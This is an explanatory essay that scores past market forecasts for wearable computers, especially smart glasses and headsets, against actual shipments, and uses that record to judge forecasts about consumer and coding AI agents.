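# Wearable Computing Forecasts as a Calibration Case for AI Agents

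## What are wearable computers and AI agents, and why compare forecasts about them?

A wearable computer is a computer that a person wears on the body and can use while doing something else. A wristband that counts steps during a run is one, but a laptop in a rucksack isn't, because its owner has to stop, sit down and open it. Since the 1990s, companies, analysts and researchers have repeatedly forecast that people would soon routinely wear computers, especially on their faces. Most forecasts for face-worn computers were several times to more than ten times too high. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and accounts, with limited human direction. Forecasters now expect agents to spread through homes and offices, and the record of wearable forecasts may help readers judge how far to trust forecasts about agents.

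### Wearable computers

The people who built early wearable computers distinguished them from computers that are merely carried. In *New Scientist Interview of Thad Starner* (Thomas, 1995), Starner, who began wearing a computer all day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1993, said that a real personal computer must be always with its owner, always on and always accessible. A pen-operated tablet isn't always accessible, because the owner must unpack it, find the stylus, look at the screen and write with both hands. Starner's own machine had a one-handed keyboard and a tiny screen in front of one eye, so he could type someone's name while shaking their hand. In a later survey of the field, Starner (2001) complained that the public judged wearables by their gadgetry, and defined them instead by the goal of a continuously worn, intelligent assistant.

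The devices on sale today come in five main forms. Wristbands and watches measure the body and show messages. Earphones count as wearable computers if they contain microphones and a processor and can respond to speech. Display-less glasses have a camera, microphones and speakers, so the wearer asks questions aloud and hears the answers. Display glasses add an image in front of one or both eyes. Headsets are larger and either replace the wearer's view of the room (virtual reality) or mix computer images into it (mixed reality). "Smart glasses" means glasses with built-in electronics, with or without a display.

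A forecast for "smart glasses" can look accurate or badly wrong depending on whether the forecaster meant to count glasses without a screen. *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, forecasts that makers will ship about 13.6 million display-less glasses, 3 million display glasses and 3.2 million mixed-reality headsets to sellers in 2026. *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports that 96% of the "AI glasses" shipped in the first half of the year had no display. Most of the glasses being shipped therefore lack the screen, the part that the visionaries of the 1990s cared about most.

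### A short history of the devices

The mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built what Thorp calls the first wearable computer at MIT between November 1960 and June 1961, to beat the odds at roulette (Thorp, 1998, *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer*). It had twelve transistors and was the size of a cigarette pack. One player timed the ball and the wheel with toe switches hidden in a shoe. The computer sent musical tones by radio to a speaker in the other player's ear, and the last tone indicated which eighth of the wheel to bet on. In the laboratory the expected gain was 44% of the stake, and the predictions also worked in Las Vegas that summer. But the hair-thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking, so the pair never got beyond small bets. Thorp had also taken a job elsewhere, and they abandoned the project.

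Sutherland's head-mounted display came next, in 1968, when the paper describing it appeared. Bradley Rhodes, another member of the MIT group, dates the display to 1966 in a timeline. *A head-mounted three dimensional display* describes spectacles holding two miniature cathode ray tubes, with half-silvered mirrors that let the wearer see the room and the computer's line drawings together, across a 40-degree field of view. The drawings had to shift as the head moved, so a mechanical arm hanging from the ceiling measured the head's position. Sutherland found the arm heavy and uncomfortable. Because the wearer could move only within a space about six feet across and three feet high, the display is more a precursor of wearable computers than an example of one.

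The display no longer had to hang from the ceiling after the company Reflection Technology began selling the Private Eye in 1989. This red monochrome screen came in a case 3.5 inches long and looked to the wearer like a 15-inch monitor 18 inches away. Hobbyists and students could build the rest of a wearable computer themselves. According to Rhodes's *A brief history of wearable computing*, Doug Platt showed the "Hip-PC" in 1991, a shoebox-sized computer with a Private Eye and a belt-mounted palmtop for a keyboard, and Carnegie Mellon students built a belt-controlled machine for reading house blueprints the same year. Platt and Starner built Starner's first reliable system in June 1993. Businesses could buy belt-worn PCs later in the decade, and 382 people registered for the first academic symposium on wearables in 1997.

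Wearable computers reached consumers much later. In 2013 Google began selling Glass, a light frame with a camera and a small display above one eye, to selected early buyers. Oculus, HTC and Sony all launched virtual-reality headsets for the home in 2016. In 2021 Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica began selling Ray-Ban glasses with cameras and speakers but no display. IDC counted 2.7 million glasses without displays in all of 2024 and about 2.25 million in the first three months of 2026.

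### From the Remembrance Agent to AI agents

Starner wanted the hardware for the software it could run, and in 1993 he wrote the first version of a program called the Remembrance Agent. *Remembrance Agent* (Rhodes and Starner, 1996) describes a later version. One half ran inside a text editor and monitored what the user was typing or reading. The other half compared those words with an index of the user's old email, notes and documents, and ranked the documents by the words they shared with the user's text. One-line summaries of the best matches appeared at the bottom of the screen, and a key combination opened the full text. The program was meant to bring up things the user would not know to search for, such as a colleague's message or a conference deadline they had forgotten existed.

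Rhodes and Starner knew that many suggestions were useless. For example, an announcement of a dance could perfectly match an email about dancing but be six months out of date. To make wrong suggestions easy to ignore, they showed each one on a single line, without colour, and changed them only every ten seconds or so.

The head-worn version, Jimminy, ran on a computer in a shoulder bag and displayed its suggestions on a Private Eye. It was meant to respond to the wearer's surroundings as well as to text. It could get the wearer's location from radio beacons and satellite positioning, but the wearer had to type in the topic of a conversation (Rhodes and Maes, 2000). It could identify the people in a room only if they wore transmitting badges. People generally didn't, so that function never got past demonstrations.

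Rhodes and Maes used "software agent" for long-lived software that monitors an environment and can act on it without direct user intervention. The Remembrance Agent fits that definition, and its makers presented it at a conference on intelligent agents. It would not count as an AI agent now, because it only displayed a line of text on a screen. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of systems in use, includes only systems that can do most of the work alone, returning to the user for critical decisions, and that can break a broad objective, such as making money, into smaller steps.

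A current consumer example is Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot finds the new price, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts the refund request. In software, the equivalent is a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex. A programmer describes a bug or a feature, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

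The lineage is real, but mistakes can now do more harm. A bad suggestion from the Remembrance Agent wasted only a glance, whereas a Dot can email the wrong person or make a purchase nobody wanted. Dots therefore have an approval step, and each approval uses up a little of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Forecasting what a machine can do, and who will use it

A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do by some date, while an adoption forecast is about how many people or firms will use it by then. The two are easy to confuse, as the 1995 interview with Starner shows. Asked for a five-year outlook, Starner put unobtrusive displays at the top of the list. That was about right. Starner's 2001 survey has a photograph of a MicroOptical display that sits in the earpiece of a pair of eyeglasses and sends its image to the eye using a small mirror in the lens.

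Starner also told Thomas that wearables would become mainstream as the equipment became less obtrusive and more powerful, and that almost every college student would want one for taking notes. This adoption forecast depended entirely on the capability forecast. The displays did shrink, but students did not adopt wearables. In 2001 Starner still described the typical wearable as a head-up display, a one-handed keyboard and a custom computer in a satchel or belt pack.

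(Starner erred in the other direction too. The interview includes a doubt that wireless networks could ever carry multimedia for a mass of consumers, along with the hope of being wrong. The networks came, and people used them through phones.)

Nobody can score the remark about students exactly because it has no date or number. When a forecast has both, the simplest score is the forecast ratio, which is the forecast value divided by the actual value. If an analyst forecast 10 million units for a year and makers shipped 2 million, the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and 0.5 means it was half the actual value.

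Calibrating forecasts means adjusting their size or confidence to match how similar forecasts have turned out. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Forecasts of quantities can be calibrated too. If a certain kind of sales forecast has usually been four times too high, a reader can divide the next one by four, or at least stop treating it as the middle of the likely range.

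The difficulty in using past forecasts to correct a new one is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases used as a baseline, because the size of the correction depends heavily on that choice. Forecasts for head-worn devices up to the early 2020s suggest cutting a new forecast sharply. Including wristbands, where some forecasts were close, makes the cut smaller. The 2025 forecasts for smart glasses were too low, so including them shows that forecasts for some devices should not have been cut at all. Each of these choices can be made honestly, but each rests on a judgement about which past cases resemble the new one, and that can't be calculated.

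### Why put agents next to glasses?

One reason to compare the forecasts is that wearables and AI agents make nearly the same promise. Starner's ideal wearable was a constant companion that would build up a model of its user and interrupt when appropriate. In its analysis of 2026, IDC still describes the goal as always-on assistance through glasses that people want to wear. OpenAI describes Dots as proactive assistants that find ways to help before the user asks. For thirty years, companies have been selling a helper that is always there, and buyers' reasons for declining one version may apply to another.

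The other reason is that both technologies need several things to be ready at once. For wearable computers, Starner's survey lists power, heat, networking, privacy and the interface. Each is a possible bottleneck, an obstacle that holds back adoption even when everything else is ready. Suppose a product needs five conditions and each has an 80% chance of being met by some date. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five are met is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A forecaster who judges each condition separately and finds it likely will therefore be far too confident about the whole. Agents need competent models, affordable computing, access to people's accounts, and users who are willing to hand over the work.

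One reason to doubt the comparison is that glasses are hardware worn on the body and agents are software. Glasses have to be manufactured, charged, and worn where others can see them, whereas OpenAI can offer Dots to people who already pay for ChatGPT. Physical limits also change slowly. Starner noted in 2001 that the energy a battery can store for its weight was rising slowly and linearly while transistor density grew exponentially. The main early obstacle for Dots, its heavy use of computing power, eased much faster. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called such features compute-heavy and said that bringing them to the masses would take a breakthrough in efficiency. A month later OpenAI had the efficiency it wanted, and the price of the cheapest subscription that included Dots fell from $100 a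 month to $20.

Multiplying the five chances together is also doubtful, because they are not really independent. In wearables, improving one condition often worsens another. As Starner pointed out, a change that corrects one deficit tends to affect the rest: a bigger battery runs longer but weighs more. That makes the joint chance lower than the simple product. With agents, some conditions improve together. Forlini reports that OpenAI's newest models give better results on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens, the units of text that a provider must pay for in computing, so quality and cost improved together. To that extent, relying on the wearable record would make a forecaster too pessimistic about agents.

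Software may still face the other obstacles on the list. In 1996, Rhodes and Starner noticed one unrelated to batteries or optics. Someone might let a colleague run the Remembrance Agent over a private email archive, but the people who wrote the emails might never have agreed to it. They were bystanders, people affected by a device or an agent they did not choose to use. An AI agent also affects bystanders when it reads a shared inbox or writes to a stranger on its owner's behalf.

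## How far off were forecasts for head-worn computers?

We can use wearable computing forecasts to correct expectations about agents only if we know how far off those forecasts were. Most of the forecasts that can be scored come from market research firms, which, unlike Starner, put numbers and dates in the reports they sold to manufacturers and investors.

The ratio of a forecast to its outcome is meaningful only if both numbers count the same devices, in the same unit, over the same period. Often nobody published a matching count. It may still be possible to find an upper limit on the outcome, and dividing the forecast by that limit gives a minimum for the ratio.

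### Belt-worn PCs and internet jewellery

In 1999 IDC estimated that the market for full PCs worn on the clothing would reach $600 million by 2003. A year later the investment bank Bear Stearns and the research firm Jupiter Communications expected sales of internet-connected devices worn on the body to pass 100 million by 2003. Bear Stearns also thought the market for purchases made on these devices would reach $1 trillion.

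Neither forecast can be compared with an exact outcome. The nearest figure comes from another research firm, Venture Development Corporation (VDC), which put worldwide shipments at just over $70 million in 2001 and expected them to grow about 51% a year, according to LinuxDevices' *VDC forecasts explosive growth for wearable computers* (2002). IDC's forecast for 2003 was nearly 4 times too high if the market grew as VDC expected, to about $160 million, and nearly 9 times too high if sales stayed flat. The true ratio is probably near the top of that range or above it, because VDC counted many devices that IDC had left out. For example, the largest supplier, Symbol Technologies, sold warehouses a wrist-worn computer with a barcode scanner on a finger ring, which few people would call a full PC.

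By a rough estimate, Bear Stearns and Jupiter's forecast was around 30 times too high, unless a mobile phone on a belt clip counts as worn. At $100 each, a small fraction of what Symbol charged, $70 million would buy 700,000 devices. With 51% annual growth, makers would have sold about 3.4 million from 2001 to 2003. If the devices cost more, makers sold fewer of them and the forecast was even further off.

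VDC forecast a market of $563 million for 2006, and its lead analyst thought the market could be well over $1.3 billion if consumer products such as "smart fabric" clothing improved enough. The forecast can't be scored because there is no outcome to compare it with.

### Google Glass and its rivals

The announcement of Google Glass set off a second round of forecasts. According to Electronics360's *Smart Glass Shipments Set to Surge* (2013), the research firm IHS thought makers could ship as many as 6.6 million smart glasses in 2016, up from 50,000 in 2012. 9to5Google's *Google Glass and competitor products could hit 9.4m sales by 2016* gives 9.4 million for what looks like the same forecast. The figures are consistent if 6.6 million is for 2016 alone and 9.4 million is the running total, because the growth IHS expected in 2013 and 2014 would then leave a plausible 2 million or so for 2015.

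IHS also had a pessimistic case, in which developers failed to write good apps and makers shipped only about a million smart glasses through 2016. IHS analyst Theo Ahadome thought the optimistic case was more likely.

The closest measure of the outcome is IDC's count of augmented-reality (AR) headsets, which add computer images to the wearer's view of the real world. *Augmented and Virtual Reality Shipments to Double Each Year Through 2020* (Campus Technology, 2016) gives that count as 100,000 for 2016. By that count, the optimistic case was 66 times too high. The pessimistic case was probably too high as well, because even 100,000 a year from 2012 to 2016 would total only half a million. The outcome therefore seems to have fallen below the forecast range of 1 million to 9.4 million, although 9to5Google had joked that nobody could go too far wrong with it.

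The Electronics360 article has a headline about a surge and gives the pessimistic case only in its last sentence. Old forecasts mostly survive in trade articles like this one, which repeat the largest number, so a collection of them probably makes analysts look more optimistic than their full reports were.

In *Google Glass Will Become A Mainstream Product And Sell Millions By 2016*, Business Insider's research arm, BI Intelligence, forecast that Google would be selling 21 million Glass units a year by the end of 2018, at about $500 each. It called this the most likely outcome. Glass launched at $1,500, and the firm's model depended most on how quickly that price fell. The investor and writer Matthew Ball says in *Why VR/AR Gets Farther Away as It Comes Into Focus* (2023) that actual sales were in the tens of thousands. Even if Google sold 100,000 units, all of them in 2018, the forecast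 was 210 times actual sales. Ball adds that Google had suggested annual sales could reach the tens of millions by 2015.

*Wearables*, the consultancy Deloitte's prediction for 2014, forecast that demand for smart glasses of all brands would rise from perhaps millions that year to tens of millions by 2016 and over 100 million by 2020. Deloitte didn't make clear whether 100 million meant one year's sales or a running total, but it was far too high either way. According to IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021*, makers shipped 11.2 million AR and virtual-reality (VR) headsets in 2021, up 92.1% from 2020. Shipments in 2020 were therefore 11.2 ÷ 1.921, or about 5.8 million, and AR devices were a small fraction of them. If Deloitte meant annual sales, its 100 million was at least 17 times too high. If it meant a running total, the forecast was still more than double Ball's count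 of under 45 million VR headsets for all brands from 2016 to early 2023.

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 1999 | 4 | $600 million of wearable PCs by 2003 | No exact count; $70 million of all wearable computers in 2001 | About 4 to 9, probably more |
| Bear Stearns and Jupiter, 2000 | 3 | Over 100 million body-worn internet devices sold by 2003 | No exact count; perhaps 3.4 million at most | About 30 or more |
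| VDC, 2002 | 4 | $563 million of wearable computers in 2006 | None | Unscored |
| IHS, 2013, optimistic | 3 | Up to 6.6 million smart glasses in 2016 | About 100,000 | 66 |
| IHS, 2013, pessimistic | 3 | About 1 million in total through 2016 | Probably under 500,000 | 2 or more |
| BI Intelligence, 2013 | 5 | 21 million Glass units a year by end of 2018 | Under 100,000 ever sold | Over 200 |
| Deloitte, 2014 | 6 | Over 100 million smart glasses by 2020 | Under 5.8 million in 2020 | Over 17 |

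### IDC's headset forecasts

These rows come from different firms, and several outcomes are guesses. IDC's headset series is better evidence because the same firm published both the forecasts and the counts for ten years.

IDC (2016) published its first worldwide AR and VR forecast that April, as Oculus, HTC and Sony were releasing home headsets. It expected 9.6 million VR and 0.4 million AR headsets in 2016, and 64.8 million VR and 45.6 million AR headsets in 2020, about 110 million in total. The VR forecast for 2016 was close, at 0.95 times the actual count of 10.1 million. The 2020 forecast was 19 times too high.

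IDC revised the forecast often. Later in 2016 it cut the 2020 figure to 76 million, mostly by lowering AR headsets from 45.6 million to 15 million. Even if AR devices made up a tenth of the 5.8 million headsets shipped in 2020, which is a generous estimate, the lower AR figure was still 26 times too high. IDC's *Worldwide Augmented and Virtual Reality Headset Market to Hit 99.4 Million Units* (2017) forecast that total for 2021, and IDC's *Demand for augmented reality/virtual reality headsets expected to rebound in 2018* (2018) forecast 68.9 million for 2022. In March 2020, with the pandemic disrupting factories, IDC expected 76.7 million in 2024. In 2022 it expected more than 50 million in 2026, then cut that to 35.1 million in December (IDC, 2022).

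Headset shipments fell to 8.8 million in 2022, according to IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023). IDC (2024) forecast 9.7 million for 2024, a rise of 44.2%, so the 2023 figure must have been about 6.7 million. TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026* reported that shipments grew 10% in 2024, which gives about 7.4 million. IDC's June forecast for 2026 totals 6.2 million mixed-reality headsets and display glasses.

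| Date of IDC forecast | Year forecast | Forecast (millions) | Outcome (millions) | Forecast ratio | Ratio per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 2016 (VR only) | 9.6 | 10.1 | 0.95 | |
| March 2020 | 2020 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 1.2 | |
| March 2022 | 2022 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 1.9 | |
| December 2022 | 2022 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 1.1 | |
| March 2024 | 2024 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 1.3 | |
| April 2016 | 2020 | 110 | 5.8 | 19 | 1.8 |
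| Late 2016 | 2020 | 76 | 5.8 | 13 | 1.9 |
| March 2017 | 2021 | 99.4 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| March 2018 | 2022 | 68.9 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| March 2020 | 2024 | 76.7 | 7.4 | 10 | 1.6 |
| March 2022 | 2026 | 50 | 6.2 (expected) | 8 | 1.5 |
| December 2022 | 2026 | 35.1 | 6.2 (expected) | 5.7 | 1.5 |

IDC's forecasts for the year already under way were fairly good. The one bad miss was in March 2022, when it expected shipments to grow by 46.9% and they fell by 20.9%. Its forecasts for four or five years ahead were always at least five times too high.

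The ratio rises with the horizon because an error in the growth rate compounds. If forecast annual growth is g and actual annual growth is a, the ratio after n years is ((1 + g)/(1 + a))ⁿ. In March 2017 IDC forecast growth of 58% a year for five years, but shipments grew about 2% a year, which gives a ratio of (1.58/1.02)⁵, or about 9. The last column of the table gives the nth root of the ratio, which shows how much faster the forecast grew than the market in an average year.

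IDC's error per year stayed at about 1.5 from 2017 on, even though its headline totals fell by half between March 2017 and March 2022. Each time, the analysts started from the latest disappointing count and again forecast steep growth. As late as 2025, IDC expected 2026 shipments to grow 87% and pass the 2021 peak of 11.2 million, according to TelecomLead. In its latest outlook, *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, IDC forecasts growth of 9.5% for 2026 and 78.6% for 2027.

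A much cruder method would have beaten every one of the long-range forecasts made from 2017 on. Suppose someone had just assumed that shipments five years later would equal last year's. In March 2017 that meant 10.1 million for 2021, a ratio of 0.9. In the same way the ratio would have been 0.95 for 2022, about 0.8 for 2024 and 1.8 for 2026. (The method fails badly for anything that does take off, as display-less glasses have since 2024.)

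The seven long-range errors aren't independent, though, because IDC made all the forecasts about one market, and two pairs of rows share an outcome. They are strong evidence that IDC was too optimistic about headsets but much weaker evidence about forecasters in general.

### Which devices count as headsets

Most of the headsets in IDC's 2016 count were "screenless viewers" such as Samsung's Gear VR, which held the user's phone behind lenses. IDC expected Oculus, HTC and Sony to ship only a little over 2 million wired headsets that year, so viewers had to make up most of the other 7.5 million or so. IDC left out viewers without electronics, such as Google's Cardboard.

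IDC reported in March 2018 that phone makers had stopped bundling the viewers with new phones and that few people wanted to buy one separately. The near-perfect 2016 forecast was therefore for a product that was about to disappear, and the forecasts for 2020 and 2021 started from a base made up mostly of that product.

Later in 2018, IDC published a forecast without the viewers, according to the trade publication Display Daily. IDC expected makers to ship 4.2 million headsets that year, up 31%, and 53.1 million in 2022. Makers shipped 8.8 million in 2022, so the forecast was 6 times the actual figure, compared with 7.8 times for the earlier forecast. Dropping the viewers explains only part of the improvement, because IDC also pushed back its expected growth in AR headsets in the same revision.

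The market also appears to have grown faster when the viewers are left out. Shipments rose from 8.4 million in 2017 to 11.2 million in 2021 with viewers included, but from about 3.2 million to 11.2 million without them, or 37% a year (assuming almost no viewers were left by 2021). Although sales of real headsets grew quickly for a while, IDC's forecast for this narrower category was still six times too high by 2022.

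More recently, IDC widened the category. Llamas and Ubrani (2025), in *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum*, forecast shipments of 14.5 million "XR" devices for 2025, combining headsets with display-less glasses. They expected this total to grow 41.6% even though shipments of VR and mixed-reality headsets were falling by 42.8%. On that definition, the 2026 total is about 19.8 million, and the March 2022 forecast of 50 million was only 2.5 times too high. Counting mixed-reality headsets alone, it was 16 times too high. The choice of category can therefore make IDC look better or worse with the same shipment figures. The ratio of 8 in the table is the fairest, because the 2022 forecast was for AR and VR headsets and IDC still tracks display glasses in that segment.

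### What the executives said

Company leaders were often vaguer than the analysts. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), was fairly precise in private. In a June 2015 internal email, *VR / AR strategy and One*, he expected VR and AR to become the next major computing platform after mobile "in about 10 years" (Zuckerberg, 2015). Three months later, he publicly called VR the next great platform but warned that it would grow slowly, as smartphones had at first (Fortune, 2015).

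The ten years ended in 2025. Ubrani and Llamas (2026) report in *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* that shipments of Meta's Quest headsets fell 42.3% that year. Their growth figure implies a total market of about 14.8 million devices, most of them glasses without a screen. At that size, head-worn computers had not become the next platform after the phone. Ball recalls that Zuckerberg had also hoped for normal-looking glasses that would save people from taking out their phones. Meta now sells millions of normal-looking glasses, but most of them have no display.

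Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic Games, is harder to score because the forecast kept changing, and the result depends on which version is quoted. In February 2016, according to Fortune (2016), Sweeney asked readers to imagine VR hardware five years ahead that was closer in shape to sunglasses than to a helmet. That forecast failed, since 78% of the headsets shipped in 2021 were Meta's Quest 2, which straps over the face. But Sweeney also told UploadVR that shrinking the display to the size of ordinary glasses would take 10 to 12 years. In January 2017, SiliconANGLE (2017) reported, Sweeney expected AR to take off in perhaps five to seven years and to look like Oakley sunglasses within 12, with a pocket device doing the computing. With 3 million display glasses expected in 2026, the longer estimates may turn out about right.

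Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, expected a significant part of the population of developed countries to have AR experiences every day, "almost like eating three meals a day" (World Economic Forum, *Apple CEO Tim Cook thinks augmented reality will become central to our lives*, 2016). According to CIO, he also expected AR to "take a while". He gave no date, so no outcome could prove the forecast wrong and it can't have a forecast ratio.

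### Kurzweil's eyeglass displays

In the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use displays built into eyeglasses, with a tiny laser drawing images directly on the retina. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil marked this prediction "Correct", citing a handful of products, including Microvision's military displays and Vuzix's video glasses. Kurzweil pointed out that the prediction never said such displays would be common.

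That's true, but Kurzweil's prediction was a capability forecast, so a few working devices were enough to satisfy it. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie objects that many of the predictions have so many loopholes that they're almost impossible to falsify. Kurzweil's grading of a prediction about common use supports this objection. The book predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009. Kurzweil marked that correct too, on evidence that included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

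Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct, which is 86%. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the same book into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the grades from nine volunteers recruited directly, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Both groups' results were well below Kurzweil's 86%, though the graders had to judge vague wording and some commenters argued that they knew too little about recent technology. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own results.

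The book's predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of them, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives totals of 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. The graders were unanimous on only five predictions, all of which they marked false. All five were about simulated presence or touch, and one was that phone calls would routinely send three-dimensional images to displays worn over the eyes.

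## Which wearable forecasts came true, and which were too low?

Analysts' headset forecasts were too high, but some wearable forecasts from the same years, and even from the same firm, were nearly right, and a few were far too low. Most of the accurate ones were for wrist-worn devices.

### Wristbands and watches

In April 2014 IDC expected makers to ship 19.2 million wearable devices that year and nearly 112 million in 2018. IDC's *Global Shipments of Wearable Devices to Reach 125.3M Units in 2018* (2018) puts the 2018 total at 125.3 million, so the ratio of the 2014 forecast to that figure is about 0.9. The later figure was also a forecast, but IDC made it two weeks before the year ended, and a small error wouldn't change the ratio much.

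To get from 19.2 million to 112 million, shipments had to grow about 55% a year. In 2017 IDC forecast almost the same growth for headsets, 58% a year, and that forecast was nine times too high. A reader could not have told from the growth rates alone which forecast to believe. The crude method of assuming no change beat IDC's long-range headset forecasts, but it would have failed here because 19.2 million is less than a sixth of the 2018 total.

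IDC also got the broad mix right. It expected smartwatches, which run extra apps, to overtake simpler activity bands by 2018. At the end of that year, it estimated that about two thirds of 72.8 million watches, or some 49 million, were smart. Its figures imply about 46 million wristbands, so smartwatches were narrowly ahead, as forecast.

IDC's forecast of the total market size was about right, but the products it named did less well. Nike, Jawbone and Pebble had all stopped making their own bands and watches by 2018. That year, Apple's watch software ran on 44.4% of smart wearables, though Apple had not yet announced its watch when IDC made the forecast in April 2014.

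IDC was less accurate about devices worn on the face. It expected self-contained devices "like Google Glass" to start shipping in the millions in 2016, but counted only about 100,000 AR headsets that year. The forecast category could include some watches, so the two figures don't give an exact ratio.

A forecast of revenue came close too. Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *Photomontage of the day*, reported that the bank Credit Suisse expected the wearables market to grow from $3 billion to $5 billion to as much as $30 billion to $50 billion in three to five years, or between 2016 and 2018. Gartner (2018), another research firm, forecast that buyers would spend $42 billion on 225 million devices in 2019, or about $187 each. At that average price, the 179 million devices Gartner gave for 2018 would have cost about $33 billion, and the 141 million for 2017 about $26 billion. The market therefore probably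 reached Credit Suisse's range only in 2018, and near the bottom. The ratio of forecast to outcome for that year is between 0.9 and 1.5, depending on which end of the range one uses.

Credit Suisse correctly predicted that the smartphone would become the hub for many small wireless devices and that Apple would be one of the big winners. By Gartner's figures, about 62% of the wearables shipped in 2018 were worn on the wrist. Gartner expected smartwatches to account for $16.2 billion of the $42 billion spent on wearables in 2019.

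Gartner's 2018 release also forecast shipments of 80.2 million head-mounted displays in 2022. IDC counted 8.8 million that year. Gartner evidently used a wider definition, since its 2017 figure was more than twice IDC's, so comparing growth is fairer. Gartner expected shipments to roughly quadruple in five years, but IDC's count rose about 5%, which makes the forecast about four times too high on that basis.

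The two firms disagreed even more about ears. For 2018 Gartner put ear-worn devices at 33.4 million, while IDC put them at under 2% of its market, or fewer than 2.5 million. IDC presumably left out most wireless earphones. If Gartner's total of 179 million is the outcome, IDC's 2014 forecast has a ratio of 0.63 instead of 0.9. (On smartwatches, where there is less to argue about, the firms' figures were 53 million and about 49 million.)

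### Phones, music players and the word "or"

An older Gartner forecast, from 2001, is harder to score. According to Assembly's *Down the Line*, Gartner predicted that more than 60% of people aged 15 to 50 in Europe and the United States would "carry or wear" a wireless computing and communications device for at least six hours a day by 2007, and that the share would be 75% by 2010.

If an ordinary mobile phone counts, the forecast easily came true. By 2007 the European Union had more mobile subscriptions than people, and the United States had about four for every five people. Some people have two subscriptions, so these figures overstate ownership, but ownership was also higher among people under 50 than in the whole population. The six-hour condition is harder to check, though most owners kept their phones with them all day. If the device has to be a smartphone, the forecast failed. Smartphone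 owners were a minority in both places in 2010, so the forecast of 75% was at least 1.5 times too high.

Gartner deserves some credit for its wording, because its analyst Jackie Fenn said the device would resemble a mobile phone more than a computer of the day. Fenn thought the most likely design was a small unit linked wirelessly to a speaker and microphone at the ear, and millions of people now use that design. Fenn also expected people to operate it by voice, but they mostly use a touchscreen. Fenn called wearable computing the next big step. The *Assembly* column's headline was about wearing a PC, and its example of a consumer product was Xybernaut's Poma, a $1,500 computer that clipped to a belt and came with a head-mounted screen.

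Gartner's forecast came true through phones rather than wearables. A phone has to come out of the pocket and occupies a hand and both eyes, which is the reason Starner gave for not counting a tablet as a wearable. Anyone who invested in belt-worn PCs because of the forecast would have lost money even though it came true. Forecasts about AI agents have the same weakness if "using an agent" can include asking a chatbot a question.

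A portable music player is a borderline wearable computer, since it has a processor and storage and people use it while running or working. Makers sold more than 3 million in 2000, and in 2001 IDC expected sales of portable devices that could play digital audio to reach 15 million by 2005. Apple alone sold more than 30 million iPods in 2005, over twice IDC's forecast for all makers. Apple had launched the iPod in 2001, the same year IDC made the forecast.

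### Warehouses

Most of the wearable computers making money in 2002 were used at work. Symbol had sold about 100,000 of its wrist computers with ring scanners at $3,500 to $5,000 each, which comes to $350 million to $500 million over several years. A worker could scan a parcel's barcode while reaching for it, and had both hands free to lift it. Symbol had spent more than $5 million developing the device, and how people used it in early tests repeatedly surprised the company.

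Vocollect, a Pittsburgh company, sold an audio-only system for warehouse workers. The warehouse's main computer sent a customer's order to a worker's wearable computer, and a voice in the worker's headphones named each item and its location. The worker spoke to control how the list was read or to report that the stock was wrong. By December 2000, about 15,000 people used the system, and Vocollect's revenue was between $10 million and $25 million.

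These numbers are far below the 100 million devices that Bear Stearns and Jupiter expected by 2003. But each product's maker had found a single task that workers repeated all day and an employer who could measure the time saved, and neither product put a screen in front of the user's eyes.

### What headsets would be able to do

In 2016, Michael Abrash, the chief scientist at Facebook's VR company Oculus, forecast what a high-end headset would offer in 2021. According to Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Predicts the Next 5 Years of VR Technology*, he expected the picture to be twice as sharp, at 30 pixels per degree, and the field of view to widen from about 100 degrees to 140. He also expected the headset to vary its focus, so that the eyes could adjust to near and far objects as they normally do.

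Drawing that many pixels 90 times a second would take about ten times as much computing as a 2016 headset. Abrash proposed foveated rendering, which draws full detail only in the small area the eye is looking at. That needs almost perfect eye tracking, and Abrash called it the riskiest of the predictions. Abrash also expected high-end headsets to be lighter and wireless, and to track bare hands.

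The table compares the forecast with headsets that people could buy. In 2021 most buyers chose the Quest 2. The Quest 3, launched in 2023, is still one of Meta's main headsets. By IDC's count, Meta makes about nine in ten mixed-reality headsets.

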